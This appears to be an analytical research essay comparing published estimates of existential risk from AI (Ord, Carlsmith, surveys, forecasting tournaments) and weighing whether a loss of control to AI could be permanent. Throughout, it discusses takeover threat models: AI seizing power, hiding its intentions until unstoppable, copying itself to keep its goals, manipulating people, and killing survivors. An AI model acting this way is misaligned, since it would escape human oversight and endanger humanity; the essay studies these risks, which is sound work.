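- it covers some of them, and the risk from the others is negligible;
- it covers some of them, and Ord did not estimate the others although they matter.

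On the third reading, Ord's full estimate of existential risk from AI would be above 10%. Aird thought at least the first four kinds could contribute substantially, so he would then have reason to worry more than he would from the published figure alone.

On the first reading, the 20% averages over very different aftermaths, so a single permanence probability for "AI" would blend them too. An AI that has seized power may work to keep it. A dictator who uses obedient AI is human and has human rivals. If AI destabilises nuclear strategy and a war follows, the survivors face the ordinary problem of rebuilding, so the relevant factor is r. In the interview, Ord talks about creating something that knocks humanity out of its position. This best fits an AI seizing power, so that is the safest event to assume when using his factors.

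### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, splits the risk more finely but covers only AI systems that seek power. It concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. They also make plans and understand what gaining power would allow them to do. He gave a probability to each of six premises about the period up to 2070, assuming that the earlier ones are true.

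| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
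| 5. This scales to "permanently disempowering" nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Permanence first appears in the fifth premise. Its 40% is the probability that AI systems disempower nearly everyone, multiplied by the probability that nobody ever undoes it. Neither probability can therefore be below 40%, and if the chance of disempowerment were 50%, the chance of permanence would have to be 80%. Carlsmith explained the number almost entirely in terms of scale. He noted that a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is very far from the complete disempowerment of humanity, and that the world might respond effectively before the damage went that far. He did not say how likely people would be to recover from disempowerment.

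The sixth premise is that permanent disempowerment would destroy the value of the future, which is a claim about ethics as much as about AI. Even if people never regained control, the systems in charge might create a good future. Carlsmith mentioned that this could happen if advanced minds converged on similar goals, or if the AI systems were conscious and happy, or partly aligned with human values. He doubted the first possibility and had not thought much about the premise. He also specified that he meant disempowerment imposed on people, since they might one day choose to share power with AI for good reasons. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) follows him in treating permanent disempowerment and existential catastrophe as separate claims.

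Ord's 20% covers both. He described the outcome as losing control of the future "in a negative way", so the figure excludes a permanent handover that goes well.

Which of Carlsmith's numbers corresponds to the conditional existential probability depends on the event a reader starts from:

- if the event is the arrival of APS systems, it is 5.1% ÷ 65% = 7.9%;
- if the event is a trillion dollars' worth of damage from power-seeking AI, it is 40% × 95% = 38%;
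- if the event is permanent disempowerment, it is 95%.

The 7.9% is the closest match for Ord's 20%. It is lower partly because Carlsmith's estimate stops at 2070 and leaves out disasters that do not involve power-seeking.

In an appendix to the same report, Carlsmith restated the argument with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. The last premise is that the systems "disempower humans at a scale that constitutes existential catastrophe". This describes the same outcome but omits the word "permanently". A reader who saw only this version could not change the assumption about permanence separately from the other assumptions in the 20%.

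In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10%, without giving new numbers for the premises. Raising the sixth premise to 100% would have produced a total of only 5.4%, and raising the first to 100% only 7.9%. Raising the fifth from 40% to 78% would have brought the total above 10%, but so would many combinations of smaller changes, so the new total does not show whether he had become more pessimistic about permanence.

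### What reviewers and superforecasters gave for the last two premises

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters, people with unusually strong forecasting records, about the same premises. Carlsmith published their results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The fourth column below shows the product of the probabilities for the two premises, which is the chance of existential catastrophe once power-seeking AI has done a trillion dollars of damage.

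| Who | Premise 5: permanent disempowerment | Premise 6: existential catastrophe | Product | Overall risk by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 95% | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 80% | 95% | 76% | 30% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 70% | 63% | 2% |
| Neel Nanda | 64% | 98% | 63% | 9% |
| Ben Levinstein | 50% | 90% | 45% | 12% |
| Christian Tarsney | 50% | 80% | 40% | 3.5% |
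| Carlsmith, 2021 | 40% | 95% | 38% | 5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 75% | 23% | 0.4% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 20% | 50% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Superforecasters, May 2023 | 5% | 40% | 2% | 1% |
| David Thorstad | 0.5% | 98% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |

Three other reviewers' answers don't fit the table. David Wallace gave 75% for the fifth premise but no estimate for the sixth. Nate Soares gave 95% for the difficulty of alignment and one combined figure, also 95%, for everything after it. An anonymous computer scientist may have misread the sixth premise.

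The reviewers disagree far more about the fifth premise than about the sixth. Thorstad, who was sceptical of permanent disempowerment in particular, thought it would almost certainly be a catastrophe if it happened. Aschenbrenner gave the sixth premise only 50%, reasoning that systems that escaped correction would probably have values only subtly different from human ones, and perhaps better. Tarsney found it plausible that humans in such a scenario ought to have handed over power anyway. The low numbers for the fifth premise are harder to interpret, because a reviewer could give one either by doubting that AI would ever take over or by expecting a takeover that people later reversed.

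The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less worried about the last three. Replacing his numbers for the fifth and sixth premises with their 5% and 40% lowers his total from 5.1% to 0.27%. Changing only the fifth gives 0.64%, and changing only the sixth gives 2.2%. He was not inclined to defer to them on the sixth, which he regards as substantially a philosophical question rather than a forecasting one. That seems right, because a good record at predicting elections or wars is some reason to trust a person's view of what AI systems will do, but a much weaker reason to trust their view of which futures are worth having.

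Dividing the superforecasters' figures can also mislead. Their medians for the first four premises multiply to 10.4%, and their median for the overall risk is 1%. Dividing the second figure by the first implies a 9.6% chance of existential catastrophe after a trillion-dollar failure, but their medians for the last two premises multiply to 2%. The group answered the overall question separately, and the medians for six questions need not multiply to the median for a seventh. An implied probability is most reliable when one person gave both figures.

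In answer to a separate question, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200, if artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists by 2070. That is less than a third of Ord's 20%, which is the same kind of estimate.

### How surveys word the question

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. An early round asked how likely it was that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and Aird records a median of 5%. Respondents could have had much milder disasters in mind, so the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), included three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". These covered future AI advances in general, a human inability to control AI, and AI advances within the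 next 100 years. Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the chance above 10%.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the general question in 2023. The next round took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median doubled to 10% while the mean rose only to 18.3%. With the three versions of the question combined, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

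About 10% of the researchers invited to the latest round of the survey replied, and AI Impacts warned that the sample probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies. The answers were more than 18 months old when they were published.

The phrase "similarly permanent", like "permanently" in Carlsmith's fifth premise, makes the chance of non-recovery part of the estimate. Suppose one researcher expects a 20% chance that AI takes control and thinks people would reverse half of all takeovers. Another expects a 10% chance and thinks none could be reversed. If neither sees any other route to extinction, both should answer 10%, and their survey answers wouldn't show that they disagree. Some respondents may also have given their chance of a takeover without considering whether it would last.

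The survey question also has no equivalent of the sixth premise, since it counts permanent disempowerment whether or not the future under AI would be good. If the whole 10% median came from disempowerment with survivors, the existential risk would be 9.5% using Carlsmith's 95% and 4% using the superforecasters' 40%. So the match between the latest median and Ord's 10% is partly a coincidence. The general question also has no deadline, while Ord's estimate covers a hundred years.

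Small changes in wording may also affect the answers. The organisers of a public event at Harvard adapted the general question and got a mean of 50.5% from the audience before the event began. They attributed the gap mainly to who chose to attend and to other differences between the surveys, including their addition of a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded". Anyone who read that word as ruling out new safeguards would have been giving something closer to a business-as-usual estimate, unlike Ord's 10%.

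### Sorting the figures

The figures fall into three groups. In some, permanence is stated, meaning the author gave a number to a separate step that mentions it. In others, it is part of the outcome's definition, so the figure includes it but a reader can't adjust it separately. In the rest, it is absent, because the outcome could be temporary.

Recent warnings from people at AI companies mostly belong to the second group, because they are about extinction. In the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Ord's similar percentage covers a broader outcome over a century, so Hubinger is far more pessimistic than Ord. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*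 reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about one in two, and that Nanda, who reviewed Carlsmith's premises, puts it at 10% or more.

| Figure | Value | Permanence | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, six premises | 5% by 2070 | Stated | "Permanently" in the fifth premise |
| Superforecasters, same premises | 1% by 2070 | Stated | The same wording |
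| Ord | 10% in 100 years | In the definition | Loss of "our whole potential" |
| Carlsmith, three premises | 5% by 2070 | In the definition | Existential catastrophe |
| Superforecasters, given AGI by 2070 | 6% by 2200 | In the definition | Existential catastrophe |
| Survey of AI experts published in 2016, given human-level AI | 18% (mean) | In the definition | "Existential catastrophe" |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 10% (median) | In the definition | "Similarly permanent" |
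| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | 0–10% in 100 years | In the definition | Extinction, or a collapse without recovery |
| 2008 conference survey | 5% by 2100 | In the definition | Extinction |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Over 10% in a decade | In the definition | Extinction |
| Irving; Nanda | About 50%; at least 10% | In the definition | Extinction |
| Early AI Impacts survey | 5% (median) | Absent | Extinction is only an example |
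| Paul Christiano, 2019 | About 10% | Absent | Average loss of future value, not a probability |
| Carlsmith, first four premises | 13.5% by 2070 | Absent | People could repair the damage |

Several other estimates in Aird's database, ranging from James Fodor's 0.05% to Buck Shlegeris's 50%, belong in the middle group because they concern existential catastrophe. Stuart Armstrong's estimate of 33–50% for humanity "not surviving" AI is harder to place because Aird could not tell whether Armstrong meant only extinction.

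The figures in the first two groups don't need to be multiplied by a further probability of permanence. The 13.5% has to be multiplied by that probability and by the probability that the damage grows into a loss of human control. Christiano's 10% can't be converted, because it is his estimate of how much a failure to align AI reduces the expected value of the future. He also called it "kind of a random number".

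Even the two figures in the stated group do not isolate the probability of permanence, because the fifth premise combines it with the chance of disempowerment. Separating the two would require an estimate of the chance of losing control, whether or not the loss lasted. But people who warn about losing control tend to describe it as permanent. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" very soon. A probability for that outcome would also include permanence.

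### Updating the chance that advanced AI arrives

Ord's first factor is easier to update. He chose 50% partly because experts and the public both gave about that figure in surveys. If a newer forecast put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%, keeping Ord's 20% would give 80% × 20% = 16%, close to the 1 in 6 he originally gave for all hazards combined.

The 16% is only an illustration, because AGI may not be the event Ord had in mind. A forecaster might define it as AI that outperforms nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI could meet that demanding standard without meeting Ord's condition, which was being more intelligent than humanity as a whole. If a quarter of the futures with such AGI never produced anything that met Ord's condition, the first factor would be 60% and the total 12%. Ord's period also ends about 20 years after 2100, so an 80% chance of AGI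 by 2100 would mean a somewhat higher chance over his period.

Differences like these can change a forecast a great deal. The superforecasters gave an 80% chance of APS systems by 2070 but only a 40% chance of AGI by then. Portfolio.hu reports that researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey gave a 50% chance of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but didn't give the same chance of automating every occupation until 2098.

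Keeping the 20% is also an assumption. Aird notes that it may apply only to a transition within Ord's hundred years, and the risk could depend on when in that period the transition comes, since an earlier one would leave less time to learn how to align such systems.

Better forecasts of when AI will arrive aren't enough to determine the total. Even if AI more intelligent than humanity were certain to arrive, Ord's 10% estimate would only double to 20%. With the first factor at 80%, raising the second from 4% to 50% would raise the total from 3.2% to 40%.

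## Judging whether a loss of control to AI could be reversed

The published AI figures don't include a separate probability that a loss of control would be permanent, so a reader who wants one has to estimate it by weighing arguments. The main argument implies a probability close to 100%.

### Why a loss of control might be permanent

Soot from a nuclear war falls out of the sky within years, and a pandemic ends when it runs out of people to infect. The survivors may be few and poor, but the disaster itself has ended, and they can take as long to rebuild as natural hazards allow. By contrast, an AI that has taken control remains and can act against anyone who tries to remove it. It can also outlast them because it doesn't age.

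In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill describes how a regime could last indefinitely. Human rulers die, fail to pass on their exact values, and face rebels, foreign enemies and inventions that upset their plans. An advanced AI could store copies of itself in several places and periodically reload the original to check that later versions still had the same goals. MacAskill was writing about an AI that enforces a constitution for a human government, but an AI that had seized power for itself could do the same.

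The argument needs three premises:

- **Complete control:** the AI controls every government, army and industry that people could use against it.
- **Lasting goals:** neither the AI nor its successors ever choose to hand power back.
- **No effective rivals:** no human group or other AI later becomes strong enough to displace it.

In *What is lock-in?*, the physicist Jess Riedel gives a similar definition. If an AI is the world's single highest decision-maker and its values never change, those values are locked in. Permanence follows almost automatically from the three premises, so the disagreement is over how likely they are to hold.

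Suppose, as an invented example, that after a loss of control there is an 80% chance that the AI's control is complete. If it is, there is a 90% chance that its goals last, and if they do, an 80% chance that no rival emerges. All three premises hold in 80% × 90% × 80% = 57.6% of cases. If the loss is permanent in 98% of those cases and in 40% of the others, the overall probability of permanence is 56.4% + 17.0%, or about 73%. A reader can therefore find each premise likely and still put the probability of permanence well below 100%.

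In *Weak point in "most important century"*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky lists lock-in among the weakest points of his case that this could be the most important century in history. He calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". However, he was defending the claim that a society could stay stable for billions of years, and a loss of control to AI could be irreversible without lasting that long. If an AI regime fell after ten thousand years but no people were left by then, it would still have ended humanity's potential.

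The premise of lasting goals is also weaker than it sounds. An AI's goals could change many times without ever changing in people's favour.

### Partial control and early warnings

An AI might take over only one country or region. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, the European Union and China because their laws and institutions differ so much. People elsewhere would keep their armies and industry, and could contain the AI or drive it out.

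MacAskill would reply that a regional lock-in can still last forever if the region comes to dominate the world or keeps a stable share of power. A stable share might not be an existential catastrophe, though, since the rest of humanity would keep much of its potential. A partial takeover could also be more violent than a complete one. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt points out that an AI without full power might kill most people because they still threatened it. He adds that the AI might also have a reason to hold back, because it might need human allies for a while.

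People might also notice a failure early and stop it. The usual reply is that a capable system would have reason to hide its intentions until it was too strong to stop. If early recoveries are possible, the permanence probability depends on what counts as a loss of control. Suppose people lose control of an AI in 100 possible centuries. In 60 of them they regain it within weeks. In the other 40 the AI gains complete control, and in 36 of those it keeps it for good. The permanence probability is 36% if any loss of control counts and 90% if only complete losses count, although the 36 catastrophes are the same. Counting early recoveries as evidence against permanence therefore requires using a chance of losing control that includes those brief losses.

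AI companies contained the unauthorised actions by AI agents that they disclosed in 2026. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes one example, the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face. These incidents are weak evidence about whether a full loss of control could be reversed, because the companies could still stop their agents, and a full loss of control means that nobody can.

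### AI that still needs people

Today's AI systems depend on people to run power stations, make chips and repair machines. If an AI took control while that was still true, people could in principle bring it down by refusing to work.

Ord's remarks to Wiblin and colleagues suggest why this might not help. He thinks an AI could gain power without robots by getting people to do things for it. Hitler and Stalin each started as one person and came to command a significant fraction of the world's military power, mostly by manipulating others. Their subjects could have brought them down by all refusing to obey at once, but that is very hard to organise, especially under surveillance.

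AI's dependence on human workers might also be temporary. Greenblatt expects that an AI with full power would probably expand industry enormously, and once machines can build and repair other machines, a strike by human workers would have no effect. The permanence probability therefore depends partly on how long people would remain necessary. Someone who thinks AI will need human miners and engineers for decades after it becomes dangerous has good reason to choose a lower probability than someone who expects automated factories to come first.

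### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss of control in which no AI seizes power. Instead, companies and governments replace people with AI one role at a time, because those that refuse fall behind their competitors.

The economy now serves people largely because it depends on their work and spending. Pay for work makes up about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. Governments also depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI did nearly all of this work, companies and governments would have much less reason to look after people. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that are funded by oil revenue instead of taxes and can give their citizens less attention.

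Disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people may stay rich but steadily lose influence over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food, land or basic freedom. Even relative disempowerment could be an existential catastrophe on Ord's definition, because people would have lost the ability to direct the world's resources towards a future they wanted.

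This scenario could happen without any single AI having complete control or wanting to keep power. Kulveit and colleagues still call the process "effectively irreversible", because the obvious remedies can make it worse. If AI takes people's jobs, for example, a government could tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. But people would then depend on a government that no longer needed them, and they would have little leverage if it cut the payments. Automated police and soldiers would remove two older safeguards, revolution and the chance that troops will refuse an order.

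The lack of a single ruler may make recovery harder. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues that the term "value lock-in" mixes up two processes. In one, an immortal power takes over the world and forbids change. In the other, competition between many parties gradually settles on whichever values are fittest. Gradual disempowerment is closer to the competitive process, so there would be nobody to overthrow. AI systems would compete with one another, but people would not necessarily gain if one displaced another.

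Jedlička thinks Kulveit and colleagues' account leaves out how societies behave, because all of its feedback loops make the problem worse. People who feel that a freedom is under threat often fight to restore it, and fear of advanced AI could cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", large enough to redirect AI development before the technology arrives. He doesn't claim that it would succeed. A failed revolt could strengthen the existing order, and past luck with new technologies doesn't guarantee luck with an AI that is cleverer than people.

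Kulveit and colleagues reply to a similar objection, that people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. They think companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, which would make coordination harder. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. However, they suggest measuring it, for example by tracking what share of major corporate decisions AI systems make.

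Jedlička's objection, if persuasive, is mainly a reason to lower the estimated chance of losing control, and only a slight reason to lower the chance that the loss would be permanent. Most of the resistance he describes would come before control was lost, while people still had jobs to leave and votes that mattered. After that, Kulveit and colleagues' case for irreversibility seems stronger, although it rests on reasoning about incentives and neither paper gives a probability.

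### Permanence without extinction

People can lose control for good without dying. Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AI systems took effectively all power, about 50% of the people then alive would die in expectation, and there would be about a 25% chance of human extinction. He calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. His estimates have three parts:

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other estimate |
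|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion that destroys what people need to live | 15% | About 30% of people die in expectation |
| The AI wants to kill people or alter them beyond recognition | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if industrial expansion does not cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die in expectation |

The three chances of extinction combine to a little under 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds roughly 25 percentage points and gives the 50% total.

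He expects survivors mainly because keeping people alive would take an AI little time and few resources. Protecting them would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so even a slight wish to keep people alive might be enough. He puts the chance that an AI would have such a wish at perhaps 85%, and the chance that the wish would be enough at about 80%, which multiply to roughly 70%.

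One commenter on the notes agreed with the reasoning but put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10–15%. Using 15% instead of 85% lowers the 70% to 12%, so most of Greenblatt's optimism about survival depends on that one guess. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* was closer to Greenblatt and thought a takeover had "more like a 50% than a 99% chance" of involving billions of deaths.

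Greenblatt doesn't think that moderate disagreements about deaths should change what people do about AI, because survivors of a takeover would still be powerless. For the permanence probability, the chance of extinction matters mainly as a minimum. If s is the chance that survivors never regain control, then after a complete takeover:

permanence = 25% + 75% × s

If survivors always regained control, permanence would still be 25%. If they regained it half the time, it would be 62.5%.

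In its May 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, considered whether AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), RAND concluded that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, but could cause great devastation if it had enough access to critical systems.

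Michael Vermeer, the report's lead author, summarised its findings in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He wrote that a nuclear war would leave survivors. Pandemics are a plausible extinction threat, but a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and an AI trying to cause extinction would still have to reach the most isolated survivors. RAND considered climate manipulation a true extinction threat, but found it unclear what part AI would play.

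These findings are little help in judging whether a loss of control would be permanent. Rodriguez thought extinction fairly unlikely in her own scenario with 800,000 survivors, but those survivors faced only hunger, cold and conflict with each other, while RAND's might share the planet with the AI that had attacked them. A comment under Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that an AI would not need to hurry, since a loss of control would probably last and leave it billions of years to act. This is a fair reply to RAND, but it assumes permanence, so the chance of extinction it implies can't be used as evidence for permanence.

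### If the future under AI were good

MacAskill points out that an AI that disempowered or killed humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilisation. Anyone who thinks a takeover would be bad in the long run must therefore think this civilisation would be worse than a human one. He suspects most of his readers would think so.

Whether a permanent takeover would be an existential catastrophe is Carlsmith's sixth premise, and it should be judged separately from the probability that a takeover is permanent. Ord's figure already leaves out handovers that go well, so a reader should lower it on this account only if they expect more of them than he did. If Ord assumed that no permanent takeovers would turn out well, and a reader thinks 20% would, the reader should multiply his figure by a further 0.8. A future with only some value doesn't count as turning out well, because it could still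 fall far short of humanity's potential.

A reader who counts the value of an AI civilisation that replaces ours should also count the value of any civilisation that might follow a pandemic or nuclear war. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would rebuild civilisation if people died out but most other mammals survived. Even if none did, he sees about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. He suggests that if these civilisations would be as good as a human one, preventing extinction might be worth about 75% less than it seems. Counting successors only for AI would make AI look too safe compared with pandemics and nuclear war.

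### Adjusting Ord's 10%

Ord's 10% already includes some allowance for permanence, so a reader should change it only in proportion to how far they disagree with him:

AI risk = 10% × q

Here q is the reader's probability that a loss of control to AI would be permanent, divided by the probability Ord assumed. The formula keeps Ord's probability that control is lost and his view of how bad the result would be. He never stated his probability of permanence, so the table shows what each q means if he assumed 100% or 50%.

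| q | AI risk | Reader's permanence if Ord assumed 100% | Reader's permanence if Ord assumed 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9% | 90% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 10% | 5% |

If Ord assumed 100%, the three values require very different beliefs:

- **q = 0.9:** People reverse one loss of control in ten. If every loss is a complete takeover with Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction, survivors regain control only about 13% of the time. This fits an AI that soon stops needing human industry and has no strong rivals.
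- **q = 0.5:** People reverse half of all losses. After complete takeovers, survivors would have to regain control two times out of three. Alternatively, complete takeovers could always be permanent, if half of all losses were partial or brief ones that people always reversed.
- **q = 0.1:** People reverse nine losses in ten. This is impossible if every loss is a complete takeover with a 25% chance of extinction. With that chance of extinction, at most 40% of losses could be complete takeovers, and people would have to reverse every loss that left survivors.

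The lowest value would put AI below Ord's figure for engineered pandemics, but it is hard to reconcile with the event Ord had in mind. That event is much closer to a complete takeover than to a failure that people catch early. A q of 0.1 is easier to defend for someone who thinks that Greenblatt's 25% is far too high and that AI will depend on people for a long time.

If Ord assumed only a 50% chance that a loss of control would be permanent, q can also be greater than 1. A reader who put that chance at 90% would have a q of 1.8 and would have to raise Ord's 10% to 18%.

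## Deriving conditional probabilities from forecasts at two levels of harm

Dividing one person's risk estimate by another person's chance of the event goes wrong when the two had different events in mind. Forecasters who give probabilities for two levels of harm, from the same hazard and by the same date, avoid most of this problem. Extinction divided by catastrophe then gives an implied conditional probability:

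P(extinction | catastrophe) = P(extinction) ÷ P(catastrophe)

The division works only if every extinction is also a catastrophe. Otherwise the top figure includes cases that the bottom one leaves out.

### The 2022 tournament

The largest set of such forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some of the experts specialised in AI, nuclear weapons or biology, and others in existential risk generally. Participants made their own forecasts, then discussed and revised them in teams. Forecasts about 2100 cannot be checked in time to reward accuracy, so for distant dates the organisers rewarded people who best predicted the other participants' forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. They also gave prizes for persuasive arguments, but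 Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially move either group towards the other.

The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. The population would have to shrink by an average of 60% every five years to fall from eight billion to 5,000 by 2100. Any extinction by that date would therefore include a catastrophe, so dividing the probability of extinction by the probability of catastrophe gives the probability of extinction given a catastrophe.

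The table gives each group's median forecasts for 2100. The AI figures come from Hadshar's write-up with the Institute, and the pathogen figures come from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* The last column shows the result of the division.

| Hazard | Forecasters | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction given catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 88 superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
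| AI | About 30 AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons | 88 superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Nuclear weapons | 13 nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 6.9% |
| Engineered pathogens | 73 superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Engineered pathogens | 7 biorisk experts | 3% | 1% | 33% |

The estimates in the pathogen rows are the least reliable. The organisers worried that a debate about how to kill everyone with a disease might produce dangerous ideas, so they asked the pathogen questions in a separate survey, where participants didn't discuss their forecasts or give written reasons. Only seven of the 14 biorisk experts answered the final round. Williams warns that the organisers recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk, so these seven are unlikely to represent the field.

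### Why AI overtakes nuclear war

Superforecasters think a nuclear catastrophe is almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, yet they think AI is about five times as likely to cause extinction. The conditional probabilities account for the change of order:

- AI: 2.13% × 17.8% = 0.38%
- Nuclear weapons: 4% × 1.85% = 0.074%

Superforecasters gave a nuclear catastrophe 1.9 times the probability of an AI catastrophe, but their forecasts imply that an AI catastrophe is 9.6 times as likely to end in extinction. Ranking AI above nuclear war on the basis of these forecasts therefore depends entirely on the higher chance that an AI catastrophe ends in extinction.

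In their teams' written arguments, forecasters noted that a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that people live in places nobody would bomb, such as the Arctic tundra and isolated Pacific islands. A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten suggests that forecasters gave AI the highest figure for extinction because an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors. But according to Hadshar, some forecasters argued that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill millions of people in remote areas.

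The experts' figures show no such reversal for AI, because the AI experts already put an AI catastrophe above the nuclear experts' figure for a nuclear one. They do seem to show one for pathogens, since the biorisk experts' 3% for a catastrophe is below the nuclear experts' 8%, while their 1% for extinction is above the nuclear experts' 0.55%. But this reversal may come from who answered which question, because each group judged its own subject. Williams reports that the experts as a whole rated biological risk below both AI and nuclear weapons for catastrophe and for extinction.

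### Where superforecasters and experts disagree

Dividing the experts' medians by the superforecasters' shows which factor separates the two groups.

| Hazard | Chance of catastrophe | Extinction given catastrophe | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5.6 times higher | 1.4 times higher | 7.9 times higher |
| Nuclear weapons | 2 times higher | 3.7 times higher | 7.4 times higher |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.75 times higher | 27 times higher | 100 times higher |

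The two groups differ about as much on extinction risk from AI as on extinction risk from nuclear weapons, but for different reasons. They nearly agree on the chance that an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, but disagree about how likely such a catastrophe is. For nuclear weapons, they are closer on the chance of a catastrophe and further apart on the chance that it would kill everyone. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that they may disagree more about nuclear winter than about the chance of conflict. Experts in other fields gave the same 8% chance of nuclear catastrophe as the nuclear experts, but only a 0.19% chance of extinction. This implies a 2.4% chance of extinction given a catastrophe, compared with 6.9% for the nuclear experts.

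Part of the gap may reflect which experts took part. According to a passage quoted by a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about existential risk is common in that movement. Another commenter pointed out that about half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

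Conditional probabilities can also vary a lot within one group. The 16 superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores gave medians of 1.82% for an AI catastrophe and 0.088% for extinction, so their conditional probability was 4.8%, about a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. Their scores might be a reason to prefer the lower number, if people who predict their colleagues well also predict the world well. Hadshar is cautious about this because superforecasters earned their high scores by predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group whose members have often discussed forecasts with each other.

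For engineered pathogens, the superforecasters cut their median for extinction by an order of magnitude between the first survey and the last, while their median for catastrophe stayed within the same order of magnitude. The implied probability of extinction given a catastrophe must have fallen substantially in a few months, although nobody in the tournament had discussed that probability.

### How the deadline changes the result

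The organisers asked for forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100. The superforecasters' conditional probabilities rise steeply from one date to the next.

| By the end of | AI catastrophe | AI extinction | Extinction given AI catastrophe | Nuclear catastrophe | Nuclear extinction | Extinction given nuclear catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.001% | 0.2% |
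| 2050 | 0.73% | 0.03% | 4% | 1.83% | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |

Perhaps the superforecasters expect later catastrophes to be deadlier because AI will be more capable and arsenals larger. The deadline may also matter, since a disaster in 2029 could take until the 2030s to kill the last survivors, and would then count as a catastrophe by 2030 but not as an extinction. Either way, the 18% comes from forecasts for 2100, and applying it to an AI catastrophe before 2030 would overstate what the superforecasters believed by a factor of 18. The reversal also depends on the date, since for 2030 they put nuclear weapons ahead of AI on both measures.

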